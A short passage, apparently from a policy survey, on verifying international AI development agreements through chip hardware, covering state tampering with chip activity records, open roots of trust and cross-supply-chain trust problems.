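A state can avoid some of these difficulties by making critical chips in a factory it controls. This doesn't work for an agreement between two rivals, since each would distrust the other's factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a state that tampers with the supply chain to disable or falsify the activity records of its own AI chips. It recommends open roots of trust as a useful step, but leaves a full solution to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About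 AI Development* (2025) points out that both sides could trust a data centre only if its chips had not been compromised by any of the many companies involved, from NVIDIA to the memory makers. It is unclear what evidence would satisfy both sides, and they might need years of joint work to produce it.
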